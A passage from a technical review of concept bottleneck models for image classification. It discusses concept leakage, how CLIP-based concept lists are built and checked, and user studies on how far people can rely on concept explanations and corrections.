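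Such weights can arise even when CLIP's scores contain the right information. Suppose the score for "yellow legs" rises with any yellow on the bird. The best classifier would then subtract part of the score for "yellow belly" to isolate the legs. This works on CLIP's scores but gives wrong results on true labels, where a yellow belly should not count against yellow legs. A person who takes the weight of "yellow belly" at face value will therefore misunderstand it.

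The swap had the opposite effect on MIT-States, a dataset whose classes are pairs such as "ripe apple". Accuracy rose from 34.0 to 52.3 percent on pairs seen in training, and from 27.9 to 66.0 percent on new pairs. Here the classifier had learned partly correct weights, and CLIP's scores were lowering its accuracy. But each class has only two concepts, and one is the object's name. The weights were right for 68.5 percent of the objects but only 34.3 percent of the attributes, so much of what the classifier had learned was to identify the object.

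Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, object that CLIP is known to be poor at naming bird species and that the result cannot be extended to ImageNet. They are right that the 8.0 percent figure should not be applied to everyday objects. But the concepts in the bird test were colours and shapes, which a model might recognise without knowing any species. MIT-States also does contain everyday objects. A test on ImageNet would need true attribute labels for its classes.

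The swap tests only the classifier, so a model with perfect weights could pass it and still explain its predictions with false scores. Applying a known rule to the model's own scores, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did on Elements, tests whether those scores are accurate. A builder with labels should run both tests.

### When accurate scores leak

Leakage can remain even after the scores agree with human labels. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, aᵢ its score and y the class. The score is free of leakage if

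I(aᵢ; y | cᵢ) = 0

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that aᵢ adds to what one knows about the class once cᵢ is known. A builder can estimate it by taking only the photographs that people labelled "white belly" and trying to predict the species from the "white belly" score alone. Any success beyond that of shuffled scores is leakage by this definition. Some of it may be harmless, since one species may really have a whiter belly than another and a yes-or-no label does not record the difference.

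On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on correct labels from the task itself. Its concept error was zero, but the trained classifier scored 0.56 on an existing measure of leakage, where 0 means no leakage. A layer trained on unsuitable pictures had a concept error of 0.49 and a lower leakage score of 0.41. A different leakage measure reversed the order, scoring the first model slightly lower than the second. So concept accuracy doesn't show how much leakage a model has, and a single leakage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

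A training loss could penalise leakage, but it would need reliable values for cᵢ. If those values came from CLIP, the loss would count CLIP's systematic errors as part of the concept's meaning and would not penalise them.

Other losses may encourage leakage. To recover lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues add a distillation loss, which rewards the final classifier for reproducing the outputs of a second classifier trained directly on the image features, without concepts. The loss therefore rewards any way of getting the second classifier's information through the bottleneck. Adding the distillation loss raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3 to 85.5 percent, but Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

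### Adding a nonlinear layer

They prevent the matrices from collapsing into one by splitting the concept layer in two and placing a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, between the parts. With this change, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more from one training run to the next.

The new layer makes the model more sensitive to its concept list, but with random strings accuracy falls 25 points from 85.5 percent to about 60 percent, still far above the 1 percent expected from guessing among 100 classes. Random strings therefore still provide most of the information the model needs. The difference in list length also matters more here than in the linear test, because some of the drop may come from having 2,500 concepts instead of 4,751.

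In principle, a nonlinear layer does not stop nonsense concepts from supporting accurate predictions. If the layer learned to reproduce the scores T v perfectly, the final classifier could still undo T and recover the image embedding. The drop must then come from imperfect reproduction of the scores, the shorter concept list or the limits of training. A better-trained layer might preserve more information about the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues make a similar point about scores that pass through an invertible nonlinear function, which a flexible enough classifier can reverse.

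The layer also lowers accuracy. Without distillation, the linear model reaches 88.0 percent and the nonlinear model 82.3 percent. A builder who accepts that loss should still repeat the nonsense control, using lists of equal length. Accuracy with the nonsense list measures how much information can pass through without meaningful concepts.

### Checking the list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a test that needs no trained bottleneck. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts with the highest standardised scores, turns the scores into shares pₖ that add up to 1 with a softmax, and computes the entropy

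H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A low H means that a few concepts stand out, which they take as a sign that the list suits the images. The maximum for 100 concepts is log 100, or about 4.605. They average H over the dataset and compare the average for a relevant list with those for the Roman law terms and the random strings.

| Dataset and scoring model | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
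| ImageNet100, SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100, CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| Birds, SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Birds, CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365, SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365, CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant concepts score clearly better than the Roman law terms on ImageNet100 and Places365. Their entropy of 3.660 corresponds to an even spread over about 39 concepts, compared with 90 for the Roman law terms. With CLIP, both lists correspond to about 88 concepts, and the difference of 0.001 is too small to choose between them. On the birds and Places365, the Roman law terms even score better with CLIP than the relevant list, which for the birds consists of attributes annotated by people. Tapli and colleagues write that the measure consistently separates relevant from irrelevant concepts across models, but their CLIP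 figures contradict this.

CLIP gives random strings a higher entropy than either list of real words, so the check may catch gibberish. But gibberish is less likely to appear in a builder's list than "nocturnal" or "black cap" for the wrong gull, and low entropy doesn't show that concepts are true or visible. A list of the class names would probably have very low entropy, because one or two names would stand out for each image.

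The check also has limited value for cleaning a list. Tapli and colleagues made a list of bird attributes and random strings, a quarter of it random strings, and removed concepts one at a time to lower the entropy. They report that 17.9 percent of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7 percent when they removed concepts blindly. But blind removal should remove a random string about 25 percent of the time, so the figures may be the share of all the random strings that each procedure removed, which would mean that more than four fifths of them were still on the list.

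## Building concept sets from images instead of class names

Asking a language model for more descriptors of "California gull" will probably reproduce the faults of the first list. Several research groups have therefore used images to help choose the phrases. Most of their methods still use class names at some step, and nearly all use CLIP to test whether a phrase fits an image, so CLIP's mistakes can affect which phrases are chosen as well as how they are scored.

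### Objects from captions, ranked by agreement

Zang and colleagues start from Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of three million web images with captions, and proceed as follows:

1. A grammatical parser finds the words in each caption that probably name objects. From "a group of king penguins walking in the snow", it takes "king penguin".
2. GPT-3 lists visual features that would help to distinguish each object in a photo.
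3. The features of all the objects go into one general list.
4. The method measures how well CLIP's scores for each feature agree with a language model's judgement, and keeps the features with the best agreement.

The captions supply only the names of objects, and GPT-3 still writes the phrases without seeing a picture. The last step is the main improvement on LaBo, because it compares each phrase with images and with knowledge about the object. The measure of agreement for a concept c is mutual information:

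I(c) = Σ_y Σ_x P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here x is CLIP's similarity between an image and the concept, and y is 1 if the language model labels the concept as relevant to the object in the caption and 0 if not. P(x, y) is how often two values occur together, and P(x) P(y) is how often they would occur together if x and y were independent. I(c) is zero when CLIP's similarity doesn't help predict the language model's label.

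Suppose that the language model considers a concept relevant to 50 of 100 images, and that CLIP's scores are simply high or low. With made-up counts and natural logarithms, three concepts might compare like this:

| High scores among the 50 relevant images | High scores among the 50 others | I(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.193 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.193 |

CLIP scores the last concept lower on the relevant images than on the others, yet this concept ranks as high as the first by mutual information. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is also high for negative relations. Someone building a concept set can remove such concepts by requiring a higher average score on the relevant images than on the others.

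In their examples, "white belly" gets a high value, while "fish-eating" and "endangered animal" get low ones. But y describes the object rather than the photograph, so if the language model lists yellow legs as an attribute of gulls, y is 1 even when water hides the legs. The ranking then favours concepts that CLIP scores high for every gull, which is the hallucination that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured. "Trunk and tusks" could also rank high just because CLIP recognises elephants.

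Rare attributes are also at a disadvantage because I(c) cannot exceed the entropy of y. If a mark belongs to one of 200 equally common species, its I(c) is at most 0.031 even if CLIP detects it perfectly, about a sixth of the value for the mediocre concept in the first row. Ranking by I(c) can therefore eliminate the only mark that separates two gull species.

To adapt the general list to a dataset, Zang and colleagues ask the language model which concepts belong to which classes, recompute I(c) on the labelled images, and rank the concepts by

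α · I(c) + (1 − α) · G(c)

where G(c) is the share of classes that have the concept. They set α between 0.7 and 0.9. The second term favours shared attributes over phrases that imply a single object, but it also makes rare marks less likely to survive.

With 200 concepts and unmodified CLIP scores, the method reaches 83.2 percent accuracy on the birds, compared with 79.7 for LaBo and 77.5 for LM4CV. But the crowdworkers' verdicts showed that some of its concepts are still non-visual or tied to a category name.

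The captions seem to matter mainly for transfer to other datasets. Zang and colleagues got similar results on birds when they took the concepts from the bird dataset instead. They also fine-tuned CLIP with concepts for ImageNet and tested it on birds. Thoroughness rose by 13.9 points with concepts from the captions and fell by 4.6 with concepts from ImageNet. Someone building a concept list for a single dataset can probably skip the captions and keep the ranking.

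### Letting the target images choose

Gare and colleagues use labelled images to select phrases for each class from a fixed pool. They remove phrases that contain class names, then use CLIP to score every image against each remaining phrase, without adding a template or a class name. They train a linear classifier on these scores and keep the phrases with the largest weights for each class. They assign a new image to the class whose phrases match it best on average.

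The table shows accuracy on ImageNet without class names. The larger pool combines VAW and LSA, two attribute vocabularies from image datasets. The rows without a cap use 16 labelled images per class and weight each phrase's vote.

| Pool | How each class gets its phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 descriptors | As GPT-3 assigned them | 15.5% |
| GPT-3 descriptors | Images choose five | 19.4% |
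| VAW and LSA | Images choose five | 23.8% |
| GPT-3 descriptors | Images choose, no cap | 18.1% |
| VAW and LSA | Images choose, no cap | 45.5% |

Choosing better phrases evidently helps in Gare and colleagues' experiments, but GPT-3's descriptors also seem to lack many useful ones. With five phrases per class, selection adds 3.9 points and the larger pool adds another 4.4. Without the five-phrase cap, changing the pool adds more than 27 points. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the selection, not the vocabulary, makes the attributes informative.

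Reaching 45.5 percent also takes 16,000 labelled images, although one image per class already gives 23.2 percent. The lists behind the 45.5 percent are too long to read, so the 23.8 percent is the relevant result for a list that people will read. Long lists also make it easier for a classifier to use scores without regard to their meaning. In a related test, Gare and colleagues trained a linear classifier on scores for 1,024 random strings and reached 65.4 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for 1,024 real attributes and 73.1 percent for CLIP's image embedding.

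These accuracies don't show that the chosen phrases are true. The classifier gives a phrase a large weight if its score helps to separate the classes, whatever the reason. If most of the California gull photographs come from beaches, "sandy" could be chosen. Gare and colleagues also observe that attribute scores rise together, so an image that scores high for "ripe" tends to score high for "red". The builder still has to ask people to check the phrases against the images.

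The main argument for this method is that attributes should suit the images being classified. For line drawings of strawberries, it chooses "heart-shaped" and "dotted" where GPT-3 had written "red". But in the accuracy tests, Gare and colleagues chose all the attributes from ordinary ImageNet photographs and reused them on the other collections. Accuracy on the sketches rose from 9.6 to 14.4 percent with five phrases from the larger pool. This shows that attributes chosen from photographs can also help with sketches, but the tests don't show how much choosing them from the sketches would help.

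The attribute pool also has to suit the subject. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs labelled with scientific names, accuracy was 3 percent using the names and rose to only 7.25 percent using about 600 attributes, many of them about people. A concept list for birds needs a pool with words for bills, wing bars and leg colours.

The same scores can be used to check, without labels, whether a concept list suits new images. Gare and colleagues average each attribute's score separately over two image collections and take the difference. In their comparison, sketches score higher than ordinary photographs on "colorless" and "gray" and lower on colour words. If new images show this pattern, concepts such as "yellow legs" will be of little use for them.

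### The same questions for every class

A language model's descriptions may include the legs of one gull but omit those of the next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* with a grid that has a row for each class and a column for each attribute, such as size, head or beak. They start from LaBo's descriptors, use GPT-4o to summarise which attributes these describe, and then have it fill in the empty cells. The grid has 37 attributes for the birds and 55 for ImageNet.

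Their main target is what they call spurious cues, such as recognising a tiger by the jungle or a dish by its smell. In an ordinary bottleneck, any class can use any concept, and so a horse can end up with a truck's cargo bed. In the grid, each class uses only its own row:

score of class j = Σ_a wⱼₐ · sim(image, cⱼₐ)

where cⱼₐ is the description of attribute a for class j. This reliably excludes concepts written for other classes. It also excludes useful negative evidence, since the lack of a black cap can no longer count in favour of the gull.

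A spurious cue remains if it is in the class's own row. The food grid has a column for surroundings, and its entry for baby back ribs mentions coleslaw and baked beans. If GPT-4o had written "jungle" in the tiger's row, the classifier could still use it.

Some columns require the object's name. The pet dataset's attributes include "breed", though its classes are breeds. For aircraft, the columns include "model" and "variant", and one heavily weighted entry for the Boeing 727-200 begins "a variant of the Boeing 727 series". A builder should read the column headings before filling in the cells, because one bad heading produces a bad phrase for every class.

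Zhang and colleagues tested the grid without training, by averaging the similarities in each row. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | LaBo's phrases | Attribute grid | Class names alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 16.2 | 25.0 | 63.4 |
| Food | 52.2 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| Flowers | 34.2 | 54.9 | 79.3 |
| Aircraft | 15.7 | 18.0 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 37.8 | 64.6 | 71.4 |

The grid does better on all five, but parts of the class names in its rows probably contribute to the gain. The row for apple pie includes "sliced apples", and the row for baby back ribs includes "pork ribs". Counting such words in each row would show how much of the gain comes from new attributes.

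The trained version has another risk. It learns a separate image feature for each attribute, so that the leg score can come from a feature meant for legs. For attribute a, the training loss on an image of class y is

−log( exp(s_ya) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢₐ) )

where sᵢₐ is the similarity between the feature and class i's description of that attribute. The loss is low only if the feature picks out the right class. If two gulls have the same leg colour but GPT-4o worded the descriptions differently, the leg feature can lower the loss by recognising the species from something else. The loss therefore rewards leakage.

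These features raise average accuracy over nine datasets from 74.0 to 77.2 percent for the classes used in training, and from 57.5 to 58.2 percent for new classes. On the birds, the full model reaches 91.9 percent for the training species but 27.8 percent for new ones. New species are harder for several reasons, including weights borrowed from species with similar names, but the gap would also appear if the features had learned species instead of attributes.

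*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* divides the description further, into part-attribute lists. It asks a language model about each visible part and ranks the answers by the same mutual information measure that Zang and colleagues use. It also trains its model to mark where each concept appears, using images in which people had outlined the parts.

The metric is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. When the model has to predict everything itself, CLIP averages 44.0 percent for bird parts alone. For parts with attributes, it averages 13.1 percent on species seen in training and 7.8 percent on new ones. Some of the drop reflects the larger number of categories, but finding a leg is evidently much easier for CLIP than finding a leg that fits a particular description.

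Combining CLIP's image encoder with the language model Llama 3 as text encoder raises the last two figures to 19.5 and 22.9 percent. With ten concepts per class, however, this combination classifies 63.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 67.8 percent for CLIP alone, so choosing by accuracy would favor the model that is worse at finding the concepts.

The added structure doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. The entry that groups three gulls under a "mid-gray mantle" is wrong for the western gull, whose back is much darker. The same entry includes "bulky sea-gull mass", which names the object. The finer descriptions also make explanations longer, with about 20 active concepts per bird image.

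### Common words and features that get names later

He and colleagues build concept sets without language models. They extend their list of common English words with pairs such as "red apple" and longer phrases such as "made of white fur", then remove any phrase that contains a class name. For each class, the method finds the most similar pictures among 200,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs and keeps the phrases that CLIP most often matches to them. It then assigns five phrases to each of the class's training images and gives the class the most frequent ones.

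The method still uses class names to find the similar pictures, but a few labelled images can replace the names. On the flower dataset, this lowers accuracy from 88.4 to 77.2 percent with one image per class, but only from 98.2 to 97.7 percent with 16. For birds, the choice of photographs may be a bigger problem. ImageNet has no class for most of the 200 species, so the closest pictures may show a relative with different markings.

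Short phrases are easier to check than LaBo's sentences, but they can still name the object. The top concepts for the polar bear include "white bear", which the string filter missed because the ImageNet class name is "ice bear". Concepts can also describe the background, such as the bear's enclosure.

Average accuracy over ten datasets is 85.6 percent with all the training images, slightly above LaBo's 85.2, but 57.8 percent with one image per class, compared with LaBo's 63.0. When He and colleagues removed all food words from the vocabulary for the food dataset, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 86.3 percent with all the images, and from 58.6 to 29.7 percent with one per class. A small training set therefore shows more clearly whether the vocabulary suits the task, probably because the classifier has too few examples to make good use of irrelevant phrases.

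Sparse decompositions work from CLIP's image embedding instead. SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), rewrites the embedding as a combination of a few words, as Gare and colleagues summarise it. With f for the image embedding and tₖ for the text embedding of word k, the method looks for weights wₖ ≥ 0 that minimise

‖f − Σₖ wₖ tₖ‖² + λ Σₖ wₖ

The first term measures how much of the image embedding the weighted words don't reproduce. The second penalises the weights, so most become zero. With ordinary similarity, "yellow" and "golden" can both score high for the same bird, but here a weight on one may make the other unnecessary. Because CLIP's embeddings emphasise objects, the object's name, such as "gull", could get most of the weight unless the builder removes it from the vocabulary.

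*Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds the features first and looks for words afterwards. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a small number of active features:

z = ReLU(W f + b), f ≈ D z

Training adjusts W, b and D so that the reconstruction is accurate and most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z then gets a name, the word whose text embedding is closest to its column in D, and a linear classifier uses the entries as concept scores. The concepts do not depend on a class list, so one set can serve many datasets.

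Building concept sets from images could find a visual attribute that no language model listed. But the features are learned before they are named, so the nearest word may describe them badly. *Discover-then-Name* reports consistent concepts with appropriate names. A reproducibility study, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed the core ideas but not the full extent of the original results, and found that many active features did not seem to match their names.

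*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes explanations from the method that show how bad a mismatch can be. The five concepts displayed for one dark bird are "landing", "Worcestershire", "wings", "Alexa" and "habit". Together they contribute 0.54 to a total of 2.02, so even perfect names would leave most of the prediction unexplained. Zhao and colleagues chose these examples to promote a competing model, but the reproducibility study points to the same fault. *Discover-then-Name* recommends a much larger autoencoder, especially for telling similar classes apart.

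### Showing examples to the language model

Zhao and colleagues return to a language model, GPT-4o, but give it a few training images along with the class name. They choose images that differ from one another as much as possible. They keep a phrase if its four highest CLIP similarities to images of the class average more than 0.20. They then merge phrases that have similar scores across the images and use each merged concept for every class its original phrases came from.

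With a small CLIP model, 545 concepts give an average accuracy of 78.3 percent over eleven datasets, while *Discover-then-Name* reaches 77.3 percent with 8,192 concepts. The phrases are also much easier to check. For the dark bird, the largest contributions come from "dark webbed feet" and "dark brown plumage".

Average accuracy is sensitive to the cut-off for the first filter. It falls to 72.7 percent at 0.25 and to 57.6 percent at 0.30, where only 145 concepts are left. Zhao and colleagues also report that their phrases match the images better than those of earlier methods, but they measure this with CLIP similarity, which they had already used to select the phrases.

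Merging can create false concepts. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be CLIP's raw scores for two phrases on image i. The method merges the phrases if

Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ / (√(Σᵢ aᵢ²) √(Σᵢ bᵢ²)) > τ

with τ between 0.9996 and 0.9999. This looks extremely strict, but raw CLIP scores are all positive and close together. If both phrases average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the value is already 0.9996 when their scores are completely unrelated. With a standard deviation of 0.015, reaching 0.9996 takes a correlation of about 0.89. Subtracting each phrase's average first would make the cut-off much easier to interpret.

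Two phrases can have highly correlated scores and still mean different things. CLIP may give "yellow legs" and "pink legs" similar scores on every gull. If the method merges them under "yellow legs", it also assigns that concept to the western gull, whose legs are pink. The merged list is shorter but contains an error that GPT-4o didn't make. The builder should read the groups of merged phrases before accepting them.

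### Matching the method to the fault

The right choice depends on which test the old list failed. If the phrases are sound but CLIP scores them badly, detector or expert labels will help more than a new list. If the list is good but incomplete, the residual and hybrid methods can add to it. For other faults, these are the main options:

| Method | Input needed | Defect addressed | Remaining risk |
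|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-based discovery (Zang and colleagues) | Captions or task images, a language model, class labels for the final ranking | Non-visual phrases and object names | Drops rare marks; CLIP may agree by recognising the object |
| Selection by target images (Gare and colleagues) | A phrase pool and labelled images | Phrases that don't suit the pictures | Useful phrases may be false |
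| Attribute grid (Zhang and colleagues) | Class names and a language model | Missing attributes and other classes' concepts | Names and backgrounds in a class's own row |
| Part-attribute pairs (*Rounded or Streamlined Head?*) | Class names, a language model and outlined parts | Parts that the list omits | False descriptions; weak localisation |
| Common-word vocabulary (He and colleagues) | Common words, unlabelled images, and class names or a few labelled images | Non-visual and wordy phrases | Object nouns and backgrounds |
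| SpLiCE | A word list and image embeddings | Overlapping concepts | Object names may dominate |
| Sparse autoencoder (*Discover-then-Name*) | A large image collection and a word list | Attributes that a language model omits | Names that don't match the features |
| Partially shared concepts (Zhao and colleagues) | Class names, labelled images and a multimodal model | Phrases written without seeing images; duplicates | Merging may give a class false concepts |

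## What a person can rely on when reading the explanation

No repair removes every fault from a concept set, so some faults will remain in the explanations people read. How much harm these faults do depends on what people infer from the explanations.

### From explanation to inference

If the score for "yellow legs" is high because the phrase names or implies a gull, the explanation is circular and makes one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose the model is right in four out of five cases when it predicts a California gull, so the odds that the prediction is right are 4 to 1. An independent sign three times as common among right predictions as among wrong ones would raise those odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent. But if the "yellow legs" score rises whenever the score for California gull does, a high score is equally common among right and wrong predictions, and the probability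 stays at 80 percent.

A false concept makes the explanation wrong even when the prediction is right. If "black cap" appears beside a correctly identified California gull, a birder may reject the prediction, while a beginner may believe the explanation and start looking for black caps on California gulls.

A missing attribute hides the real reason for a prediction, because the explanation can only use concepts on the list. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the same scene classifier twice, using the concept labels of two different image collections. With the first collection, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With the second, which probably had few or no ice rinks, they were "plaything" and "road". This method fits an explanation to a finished network, but a bottleneck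 is also limited to the concepts on its list.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks recognise concepts first and classes afterwards. On a scale that adjusts for how common each label is, the median score for detecting a bird attribute was 2.3 percent, compared with 65.9 percent for a species. A network that detects species so much more easily than attributes such as leg colour probably doesn't use those attributes to identify the species. The gap may be exaggerated, since they trained only a simple linear model on general image features to detect the attributes.

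### Why a plausible explanation can mislead more

Some wrong concepts are easy to spot. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that linked the class "drake", a male duck, to "Rihanna" and "lyric", because its text encoder associated the word more strongly with the singer Drake than with the bird. The two concepts contributed only about 0.01 percent of the class score. A plausible concept such as "yellow legs" is harder to judge. If the legs are in fact yellow, the reader can confirm the phrase against the photograph and still be wrong about why the model chose the species.

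User studies of concept bottlenecks have not tested this argument directly, but research on other kinds of explanation partly supports it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a system gave the right decision with a flawed explanation. Most participants tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubt the decision. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a study in which researchers argued that explanations increase trust, so people accept suggestions whether or not they are correct.

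How well people judge when to trust a model seems to depend on the type of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) concludes that good example-based explanations, which show similar cases, can make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. It also cites an earlier study in which feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. A list of concepts is closer to a feature-based explanation, so the risk of overconfidence may be smaller than the results for examples suggest.

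### Two sparrows and six concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They analysed answers from 705 people. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items without feedback. One group had no help, a second saw the model's prediction, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and watch the prediction change.

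Six small classifiers, trained on the bird dataset's own attribute labels, used CLIP's image features to detect concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". The concepts did not come from a language model, and CLIP did not score them against text. Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. These conditions made the reader's task much easier than it is with a typical CLIP-based explanation.

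They chose the items so that the model was right 80 percent of the time. The participants' accuracy was as follows:

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better on the birds than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80 percent, so the concepts added at most three points.

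The averages also obscure how people did when the model was wrong. On bird photographs that the model got wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60 percent of the time. The published averages imply about 69 percent for people without help and about 50 percent for people with fixed concepts. These differences were not significant, and each person saw only two such photographs, but the results give no sign that the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes. Fixed concepts did give some protection on the emails. When the model was wrong, people who had them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the prediction.

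About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on birds rises to 86 percent, significantly higher than that of the group that saw only the prediction. Accuracy was also higher on photographs where people changed a concept (88 percent) than where they didn't (79 percent). Editing may not explain these differences, because more motivated people may have edited more, and people may have edited concepts on the easier pictures. On the emails, whose concepts were vaguer, editing made no significant difference.

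People changed 33 percent of the bird concepts that disagreed with the reference labels and 5 percent of the rest. They were evidently looking at the pictures, but they left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. They would probably have missed more if the features had been small or partly hidden.

Bogani and colleagues also explored whether wrong concepts make people reject correct predictions. When participants could not edit the concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.72. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an increase in the odds. The trend differed significantly from the one in the group that could edit concepts, which suggests that being able to correct a concept makes people less likely to reject the whole prediction.

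### How many concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues kept to six concepts partly because of an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In it, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs of scenes and tried to work out which of four classes a model had predicted. Three groups were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see, and the interface turned their marks into class scores. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead.

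| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's prediction, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. Even with eight concepts and a sound explanation, people lost about 35 points because they made mistakes in recognising everyday objects. They are unlikely to find leg colours and wing bars easier to recognise.

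When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82 percent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats up to eight as the best range for human accuracy. The recognition figures support a short list, but the guesses hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. With about 31 people per group, a difference of one or two points means little.

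Srivastava and colleagues recommend a limit of five concepts per class. People can handle that many, provided that the limit applies to the concepts the model uses and not just to those displayed.

### Correcting a score by hand

Users can in principle repair a wrong prediction by changing a concept score and letting the final classifier recompute the class. This works only if the classifier uses the score as a measure of what the concept's label describes.

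The made-up gull from the beginning shows what can go wrong. Its standardised score for "yellow legs" was 1.5, and the model preferred California gull to common tern by 2.80 to −1.38. Suppose the bird is standing in deep water, and a careful user changes the score to −1.5 because no yellow legs are visible. The class scores become

California gull: −1.5 × 1.2 + 0.40 + 0.60 = −0.80

common tern: −1.5 × (−0.4) + 0.32 − 1.10 = −0.18

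The model now predicts a tern. The user made a true statement about the photograph, but the classifier had learned to use the score as evidence of the species. The scale is also unclear, because the screen doesn't show whether "absent" should mean −1.5, −1 or 0. With −1, the model would still have predicted the gull.

*CHOQOLATE* notes that vision-language models entangle related concepts, so the scores for those concepts rise together. A user who lowers the score for "yellow legs" may leave "yellow feet" and "bright legs" high, which gives the classifier a combination of scores that did not occur in its training data.

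Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect with their robot drawings, where the true value of every concept is known. They replaced the concepts that the model was unsure about with the true values and recorded how often it named the right one of two robot types:

| Concept list | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the true rule, correct training labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
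| Incomplete list, correct training labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

The second and third rows have the same concepts but different sources for the labels. Using true labels raised accuracy by 8 points in one model and lowered it by 18 points in the other, a Label-free CBM, leaving that model little better than chance.

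To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed no answer, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the classifier relied on leaked information in the exact scores, which any correction destroys. Part of the loss may come from the change of scale, as in Yun and colleagues' swap test. In either case, the user's correction lowers accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets.

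Even with a sound model, the benefit of corrections depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model given the drawings, each right about 80 percent of the time. With correct training labels, the expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the possible gain and the language model's only 11 percent. The concept that most often needed correcting was whether the robots had knees, and the language model's answers on it were guesses.

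A builder can check in advance whether corrections could work. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests whether concept scores change when the matching parts of the bird are covered. If the score for "yellow legs" stays the same when a grey patch covers the legs, asking users to correct it makes little sense.

### Interventions on classes and groups of concepts

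Selvaraj and colleagues call their repair of the confused gulls and terns an "intervention", but they added phrases, and no user changed a score. Editing scores could hardly have separated the species, because even the human concept labels were nearly the same for both species in each pair.

Errors on the four species fell from 66 to 36 out of 119 test photographs. But the model classified about 65 more photographs correctly overall, so more than half of the improvement came from species that received no new phrases. This may be because the main classifier was retrained, or because the model mistook fewer other birds for gulls and terns. A fair comparison would require retraining the classifier for equally long without the new phrases.

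*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* tests edits to whole groups of concepts on a task where the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds without being misled by water or land in the background. Before the edits, five versions of the model had accuracies between 52.9 and 54.3 percent on 140 photographs, half of each kind of bird. Setting all bird concepts to zero lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 12.9 points. Leaving the bird concepts unchanged and multiplying all others by 0.1 raised it by 4.3 to 6.4 points.

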